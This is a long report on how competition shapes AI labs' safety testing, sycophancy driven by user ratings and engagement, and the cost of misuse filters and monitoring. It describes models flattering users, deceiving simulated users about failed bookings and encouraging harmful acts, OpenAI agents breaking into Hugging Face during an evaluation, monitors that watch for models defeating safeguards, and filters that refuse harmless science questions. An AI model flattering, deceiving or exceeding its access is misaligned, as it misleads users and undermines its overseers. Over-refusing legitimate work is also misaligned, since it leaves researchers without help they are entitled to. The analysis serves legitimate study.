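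METR, a nonprofit evaluator, publicly made a complaint similar to that of the anonymous testers. It said it had "relatively little time" to test o3, less than it had for OpenAI's earlier o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

Comparing GPT-4's six months of testing with a few days for newer models exaggerates the difference. The six months probably included time to fix what the testers found, and OpenAI had far fewer ready-made tests then. The company said automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are."

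Two of the critics' complaints don't depend on how many days testing lasted. One is that OpenAI had committed to testing customized versions of its models but, according to the *Financial Times*, had done so only with older, less capable ones. Such a test involves training a model further on, say, virology and seeing how much it could then help someone trying to make a virus more contagious. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said the public deserved to know if OpenAI wasn't keeping its commitment. Automating tests does little to address this complaint, because testing the standard model faster doesn't replace a missing test of a customized one.

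The other complaint is that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, and then released something slightly different. OpenAI replied that the tested and released versions were nearly identical. Its *o3-mini System Card* confirms the practice for a smaller model. OpenAI ran its red teaming (having people try to provoke harmful behavior) and two persuasion tests on a near-final checkpoint, and everything else on the final model. According to the system card, the final model differed only by small improvements in the last stage of training, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. That is plausible if the changes were small, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word that they were.

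The o3 case is good evidence that competition made testing faster and some evidence that it made testing worse. It isn't evidence that OpenAI overruled a specific warning about the model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and offered it to all its free users within days, but published no safety report with the model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that the missing report seemed to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in 2024.

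Twenty-two days after the release, on April 16, Google published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests. The card had only a short section on safety. Google followed with details of specific tests on April 28. These showed that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, though not to a level Google considered dangerous. Most of these dates come from TIME.

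Google said that it had run its safety tests before the release and hadn't published a card because the model was "experimental," but a model that hundreds of millions of people can use isn't an experiment in the ordinary sense. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also attributes the lack of detail to the company's policy of publishing a full technical report only once for each family of models, after general release. As a result, people can use a model for months before they can read the full report.

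In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It has a technical defense, because the wording of its promise to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risks doesn't set a deadline.

A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late or short. The stronger evidence against Google is its statement to TIME that it gave the model to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, only after the release. The institute's findings could therefore have led Google to change or withdraw the model, but not to delay its release.

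Other labs were also slow to publish safety documents that year. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing the tool, the same delay as Google's card. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model." TIME reported at the end of August that xAI still hadn't published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July. These delays could have come from competition, understaffing or indifference, and nothing the companies have said shows which.

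### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI published safety documentation more promptly for Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. It released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it announced the model's release. The company had paused some work on Astra in August because of the model's hacking abilities, so in this case a safety concern delayed development.

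Some of the testing also came earlier than before. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then introduced alignment tests that a model has to pass before staff can use it widely. Earlier testing makes sense for a model that could do damage inside the company before its public launch.

OpenAI also had external testers check Astra for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Gray Swan, a security company, tested it for prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file causes a model to follow someone else's instructions. The staged launch described in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also left only a little time to notice problems before subscribers got the model.

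OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its summary for the launch, describes these tests but not how long they took. A detailed report on launch day could follow four months of testing or one intensive week.

The company corrected the card several times. On September 9 it added that finding no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings." It also removed a chart that it considered confusing. On September 22 it corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test incorrectly. With more time, the company might have caught these problems before the launch. But a lab that publishes a long report and corrects it in public probably deserves more trust than one that publishes six pages and never revises them, even though the corrections make it look worse.

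Google has also become faster at publishing model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the latest update to the Gemini 3 Pro card to November 18, 2025. Google released the model that same day, so users had a card from the start.

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord that calls for each of them to use an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the results and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, requiring every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because racing labs would put all the rest into capability research. Adding a common limit on capability research, which the accord lacks, would lower it to 4%.

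### Is a shorter test a weaker one?

Whether a shorter testing period weakens safety testing depends on what the time was used for. OpenAI tested Astra's behavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If each took ten minutes, running them one after another would take just over a year, but a thousand copies of the model could finish in nine hours. A lab with enough chips can therefore shorten this kind of test without making it less thorough.

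Testers who don't know what they are looking for need more time. One person familiar with GPT-4's evaluation said that its dangerous capabilities emerged two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. Suppose that a team of experts takes two months on average to find a particular problem and has the same chance of finding it each day. The team would find the problem about 95% of the time within six months, but only about 11% of the time within one week. Eight such teams working for one week would find it about 61% of the time, if they didn't duplicate one another's work. Adding testers can therefore make up for some of the lost time, but a lab would have to recruit and pay them, and few people can do this work.

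GPT-4 was also an unusually new kind of product. When a lab releases a slightly improved model every few months, its testers already know a lot about the previous one, and a week spent testing the changes may be enough. But many small changes can add up, and a model may have gained an ability nobody thought to check for.

A lab that starts safety testing early has more time, but the model it tests will change before release. If it waits for the final version, it has less time to test. For o3-mini, OpenAI ran slow human tests on a near-final version and most other tests on the final one, which is a reasonable compromise. It would be safer to also repeat a few of the human tests at the end and to stop changing the model while they run. Competition makes it difficult to leave the model alone, because engineers can almost always find another improvement to make in the final week.

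Some failures of safety testing have little to do with how long it lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, a fault that OpenAI's standard tests weren't designed to catch. Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and running the same tests for another month wouldn't solve that.

Outsiders could judge much better whether competition is weakening tests if labs published when each group of testers got access, when it had to finish and which version of the model it tested. The British lawmakers asked Google for the names of its outside testers and exact testing timelines. A lab could provide both without revealing much to its competitors, and managers would find it harder to give testers only one week if the schedule would become public.

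## Do growth targets change how models treat their users?

Growth metrics changed ChatGPT's behavior at least once. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version that flattered users, after adding user ratings to its training and finding that test users returned to it more often. Experiments show that people rate flattering answers more highly and that a model trained on such ratings can learn to mislead the people who give them. Models still flattered users in 2026, but some models without customers do it too, so growth targets can't be the whole explanation.

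### How a business measure gets into a model

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A model can become sycophantic through its training or through the lab's choice of which version to release, even if no manager asks for it.

In reinforcement learning, training steers a model toward answers that score well. The score usually combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a frank answer gets 8 points for quality and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 for quality and 9 from users. If user ratings make up a tenth of the score, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up more than a third, the flattering answer wins, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

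A lab can also train several versions of a model and compare them in an A/B test, which gives each version to a different group of users. If flattery brings people back, the most flattering version will tend to have the highest return rate. A lab that chooses by return rate will then release a sycophantic model, even if it kept user ratings out of the training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

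An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model more sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

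The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results. It chose to release the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

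OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, the company began returning everyone to an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight, sometimes try new versions on volunteers first, and announce even small updates.

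*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Four employees said that users preferred the winning version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says that A/B tests measure "usage patterns" but doesn't say that HH had a better return rate.

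The two accounts also differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it later admitted. In both accounts, managers had heard doubts and launched anyway because users liked the product.

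The withdrawal was also only a partial fix. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, although Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company aims for healthy engagement and watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." That is a fair reason to measure it, but people also return to something that flatters them, so a high return rate could result from either.

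### Training a model on nothing but ratings

Researchers had described the danger five months before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. They tried four kinds of conversation and designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior.

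| Conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Having gone ahead with the action | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

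Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Even when Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Training on ratings should produce this result, because a model that can tell the users apart pleases all of them, while one that encouraged everyone would displease 98 in 100.

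A lab would have trouble noticing this harm, because the models trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding examples of safe behavior, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. But in the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

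The experiment exaggerates what a lab would do. No real people took part, the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and in the basic setup ratings were the only reward. OpenAI combined ratings with other signals, and its failure was much milder and quickly visible to users. The result about minorities of users carries over best to real labs, because it doesn't require most users to rate bad responses highly.

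### Which answers people prefer

The researchers designed the simulated users to like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants, that tested whether real people like it too. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

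Researchers tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

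In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read an answer that supported or criticized them. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to treat their behavior as justified or unjustified.

| Effect of the supportive answer, compared with the critical one | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
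|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the supportive answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again. Participants trusted an answer less when told it came from an AI instead of a person, but the answer influenced their judgment just as much.

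Cheng and colleagues' experiment had no neutral condition, which limits what labs can learn from the comparison. Participants who disliked the critical chatbot may have disliked being told they were wrong, perhaps unfairly, by a program that had heard only a few messages. They might have been just as happy with a balanced one. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. OpenAI's A/B test, as employees described it to the Times, partly addresses these weaknesses because it measured whether users actually came back and compared two ordinary versions of a product.

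### Do current models still flatter people?

Most of the models in those experiments are now old. Measurements from 2026 show that newer models still have the problem, though its severity depends on what researchers count and where they look.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 answers to conflicts from the same Reddit forum to compare each company's consumer app with its API. They counted four behaviors: validating a user who was in the wrong, softening criticism, accepting the user's description of events, and telling both sides of a conflict that they were right.

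| Model | Sycophantic answers in the app | Sycophantic answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

The three American products were more sycophantic in the app, where companies compete for the public's attention, than through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that companies may give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, but their study can't show the cause. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its app, mainly because the app told both sides they were right 43% of the time, compared with 82% for the API. The rates also count some ordinary politeness as sycophancy, since a considerate friend would often soften criticism too.

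OpenAI has improved on praise. In an earlier study that Klem and Peters cite, the average intensity of ChatGPT's praise fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with its successor, GPT-5. Anthropic reports low scores for its own models. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on the company's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. That automated audit looks for unprompted, excessive praise, agreement or apology, so it could miss a model that gives in when a user insists.

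*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give in to a user who keeps arguing for a mistaken view. An AI played the user and argued with each model for up to 25 turns, making a new argument each time. The test used 100 questions that assumed something false and 100 that assumed a stereotype, and recorded when a model asserted the mistaken view itself.

| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
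|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of questions where the model didn't give the correct answer in the first place. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own score, though a human checker agreed with its judgments on 88% of a sample.

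Lack of knowledge explains little of why the models gave in to users. Where their written reasoning was available, it still contained the correct view in 50% to 89% of the turns in which they gave in. When one user wrongly insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie, but its reply agreed with the user.

OpenAI's model did best in this test, while ChatGPT did worst in the comparison of apps. The two tests covered different models and behaviors, so both results can be right. A lab could easily choose the test that made it look good.

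### Flattery without customers

If growth targets were the main cause of sycophancy, models that nobody was selling should have much less of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked for sycophancy in three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally, in preference training, to give the kind of answer people prefer when they compare two. Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy.

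Yang and colleagues measured three types of sycophancy in each model, for nine comparisons in all. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the test of social sycophancy, which is similar to the one Klem and Peters used, the average score was 47% after the first stage of training. It rose to 78% after the models learned from example answers and was the same at the end.

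So a lab can train a model that flatters users without looking at any business measure. But these models were trained on fixed sets of comparisons, not on users' clicks in a product, so the result doesn't rule out thumbs-up ratings as a contributor. OpenAI saw a noticeable change in GPT-4o within one update. Most likely, ordinary training creates the bulk of the tendency, and ratings and return rates can add to it or discourage a lab from removing it.

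### What each kind of revenue rewards

Under a flat subscription fee, heavy use costs a lab money, but a cancellation costs it more. Suppose the lab keeps $14 a month from each subscriber after costs, and 5% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays 20 months and is worth $280. If a warmer model encourages enough extra use to cost the lab another $1 a month per subscriber but lowers cancellations to 4%, the average subscriber stays 25 months and is worth $325. The lab therefore has a good reason to want people to feel attached to the product, even though it has no reason to want long conversations for their own sake.

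Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that subscriber cancellations remained a challenge for OpenAI in April 2026, and that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

Under metered billing, a lab earns more when its models write longer answers or take extra steps, but most of the customers are businesses, which check their bills. A company that pays for a coding assistant also loses money if the assistant praises a broken design. This should make flattery less profitable for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses.

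The protection is weaker when the business customer sells companionship. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating AI friends, ran on OpenAI's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users showed signs of troubling dependence when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. OpenAI's staff argued over whether to allow this use of its technology, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI then, said that some of the later harm to ChatGPT users had been foreseen.

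Advertising rewards attention, because it turns each message from a free user into a chance to earn money.

The measurements don't closely match these incentives. Google makes most of its money from advertising, yet its Gemini app was the least sycophantic of the four that Klem and Peters tested. Claude's app was slightly more sycophantic than Gemini's, despite Anthropic's business customers. Four products are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a company's main source of income may have little influence on the team that writes a chatbot's instructions.

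### Code orange and code red

OpenAI faced another conflict between growth and restraint after it made ChatGPT safer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions, but some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That month Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. OpenAI also gave users a choice of personalities.

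On December 1, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo. He wanted more resources for ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising, according to Fortune (2025). Newsday lists speed, reliability and personalization among the improvements he asked for. The Wall Street Journal later reported that he also called for "better use of user signals," which Low (2025) says includes one-click feedback from users, as opposed to evaluations by professionals. OpenAI had identified that kind of feedback as a likely contributor to the GPT-4o failure seven months earlier.

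Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interprets the memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if doing so made its models more sycophantic. That goes further than the quoted words. Users often give a thumbs-down to a wrong answer, and a lab would be foolish to ignore that feedback. OpenAI could also have used the signals alongside the sycophancy tests it had promised in May. ChatGPT's high score in the 2026 comparison of apps is consistent with Futurism's interpretation, but nobody has shown that the memo contributed to that score.

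Altman postponed a source of income in order to keep users, so the pressure didn't come from advertisers. Competition for users was enough.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

After a short delay, OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026, that it would test ads for adults in the United States who used ChatGPT for free or through Go, its $8 plan. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads won't influence answers, that advertisers won't see conversations, and that ads will appear below answers, separate and clearly labeled. The Plus, Pro and business plans would stay free of ads. During the test, OpenAI would not show ads to people it believed were under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. When the test began, free users could also refuse ads if they accepted fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI.

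The ban on ads near mental health topics matters because, if OpenAI applies it well, the company earns no advertising money from the long emotional conversations that worry people most. But NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how a chatbot could reliably recognize a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. Someone who asks for a diet plan may have an eating disorder and never mention it.

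NYU Stern's other objection is that users can't check whether a lab has adjusted its model to favor a product. Researchers could partly test this by sending the same questions to accounts with and without ads. But if OpenAI trained one model to be slightly more commercial for everyone, they would find no difference between the accounts.

OpenAI also promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This rules out the crudest version of the problem, but a lab can still optimize for the number of daily users. Someone who opens ChatGPT for five minutes every day spends less time on it each week than someone who uses it once a week for an hour, but adds more to the daily user count. The promise wouldn't have prevented the test that favored the HH version of GPT-4o, or the goal of 5% more daily users.

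### Harm to vulnerable users

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, including one filed in August by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline to him but also discouraged him from telling his family. Families have brought similar suits against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the deaths of minors. The suits allege, but do not establish, that the products contributed to the deaths. The HH update alone can't explain what happened to Raine, because he began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before OpenAI released the update.

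After the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, though some of the 50 may have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

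OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Even if all seven got much worse, the average rating and the return rate would hardly change. If they came back every day because they couldn't stop, the return rate would go up slightly.

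## What do safeguards and restricted releases cost a lab?

Safeguards use chip time, block some harmless work and stop some customers from buying what they want. The chip time they need can fall quickly. Anthropic's filter to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons added 23.7% to the compute for answering requests in 2025, and its successor adds about 1%. OpenAI's newer monitoring adds about 20%, but only to the work it covers, which is mostly research. Labs also hold back whole models, sometimes for safety and sometimes because they lack chips. Anthropic appears to limit Claude Mythos mainly for safety, while OpenAI seems to have delayed GPT-6 Astra for most customers mainly because of capacity.

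### How a misuse filter works

A misuse filter is usually a separate AI model, called a classifier, that reads what the customer and the main model write and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a written set of rules, or "constitution." Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that under these rules Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most strictly controlled toxic chemicals.

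In the first version, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer as Claude wrote it. The system blocked the exchange if a score passed a threshold that Anthropic chooses. A lower threshold stops more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones.

A filter that checks an answer as the model writes it keeps the delay short. If the filter waited for the complete answer, customers would see nothing until the model finished.

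### From 23.7% to about 1%

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers added 23.7% to inference compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude's website. The classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

Adding a filter reduces the number of requests a lab can serve with a fixed number of chips. Suppose a lab's chips can process 1,200 requests an hour, and a filter makes each request take 20% more compute. The chips can then process 1,200 ÷ 1.2 = 1,000 requests an hour, or 16.7% fewer. A 23.7% overhead would reduce capacity by 19.2%, and a 1% overhead would reduce it by about 1%.

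*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers reduced the compute their filter uses. They first replaced its two classifiers with a single one that reads the request and the answer together, which worked better but used 50% more compute.

Next they split the work between two classifiers. A small one checks every exchange and passes the most suspicious, about 10%, to one three times its size. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs a third of a unit, and the pair averages 0.43 units. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the cost further.

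Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while it writes. In one example, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe checks all traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it.

The table shows the effect of each step, assuming that the starting filter added 23.7%, as in the 2025 paper, and that the chips could answer 1,000 requests without a filter.

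| Filter | Cost relative to the old filter | Added compute | Requests answered | Refusals per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 23.7% | 808 | 73 |
| One classifier reads both | 150% | 35.6% | 738 | 38 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 6.6% | 938 | 36 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 992 | 50 |

The last estimate of added compute is close to Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the second classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it protects.

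Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for customers in the first half of 2026. If 1% of that went to a filter like this, the filter cost about $24 million. At 23.7%, it would have cost about $560 million. If Anthropic couldn't get more chips to run the more expensive filter, it would have had to turn away about 18% of the requests it served. A proportional drop in revenue would have been about $3 billion.

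These costs affect whether a lab uses a safeguard at all. The 2025 paper presented the first version as practical to deploy. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that its compute cost and refusals had "limited the deployment viability of their system." Commercial pressure gives a lab a good reason to fund research into cheaper filters, but also a reason to delay using an expensive filter until that research succeeds.

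Anthropic's 1% covers only the dangers from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A lab that also wants to filter requests for help with hacking needs more or broader classifiers, which will raise the total.

### What OpenAI's 20% covers

OpenAI monitors mainly for misbehavior by its own models, not by customers. The company expanded this monitoring in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored," and says it varies a lot between workloads.

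The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, because the model must attempt a task before the lab can score the attempt. After August 7, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to all inference in which Astra uses tools. OpenAI wrote this before it released Astra and was describing its research controls, so the requirement may not apply to customers' agents, although its literal wording would include them.

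The 20% is a share of the compute used for monitored inference, not of all OpenAI's compute, and the company hasn't published how much of its compute that inference uses. If monitored inference took 10% of a lab's compute, monitoring would add 2% to the total; if it took 30%, monitoring would add 6%. In the second case, a lab with no spare chips would have to do about 5.7% less of everything else.

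OpenAI's system also starts with checks of the model's internal activity on every token, which take little compute, and passes suspicious cases to checks that take more. It probably costs more to run than Anthropic's filter because its later stages do much more. A filter for weapons questions only has to assess a conversation, while OpenAI's automated investigators examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

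The monitoring uses staff time too. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A false alarm can therefore interrupt a research run.

OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin. Customers could still lose capacity if the monitoring uses chips that would otherwise have served them. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said that OpenAI had moved a lot of compute to alignment research and the new monitoring, but he didn't say what had used that compute before. OpenAI had paused some training that summer, so much of it may have come from capability research.

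Weak monitoring can be expensive as well. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from strengthening its security afterward, but gave no figure.

### When filters block harmless work

Anthropic tested the newer filter on a month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of them. Some of those may have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals was at most 0.05%. Anthropic describes this as an 87% improvement on the first version's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own implementation of the older design, which refused 0.073% of requests. The newer filter refused about a third fewer than that.

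The average refusal rate doesn't show who gets refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. A filter could refuse almost nobody who wants help with a novel or a tax form and still often refuse a chemist's harmless questions.

Anthropic made this trade-off openly when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable has additional filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a filter detects one of these subjects, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus, so many biologists could hardly use Fable.

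The 5% and the earlier 0.05% are closer than they look, because a session can contain many requests. If each request had a 0.05% chance of triggering a filter, a session of 100 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one interruption. But many sessions are shorter than that, and Fable's filters are broader, so they probably interrupt a larger share of requests.

A weaker answer is better than a refusal, but it may not help with the hardest work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. That makes it a safe substitute, but it also means that a researcher with a legitimate reason to ask gets poor help.

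Anthropic acknowledged that its filters would catch harmless requests and frustrate some users. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable as limiting what users can do "in an unprecedented way." Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, presents the next Opus model, Opus 5, as Anthropic's answer to only some of the complaints about Fable. Opus 5 was also cheaper to run and better at many tasks, so customers had other reasons to prefer it.

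Data retention gave business customers another reason to dislike the safeguards. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including traffic that reached the models through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train on this data and said it needed the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false alarms. A bank or hospital with strict data rules might still decide not to use the models.

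### One model, two products

Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable, which has strong safeguards, to everyone, and offers Mythos, which has some of those safeguards removed, to organizations it has approved. Anthropic's original arrangement was more restrictive.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a first version, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 150 organizations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. These security specialists and companies that maintain critical software worked with Anthropic in a program called Project Glasswing, which gave defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse.

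On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners, saying its safeguards were now strong enough. Testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around them and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress toward one in a short test.

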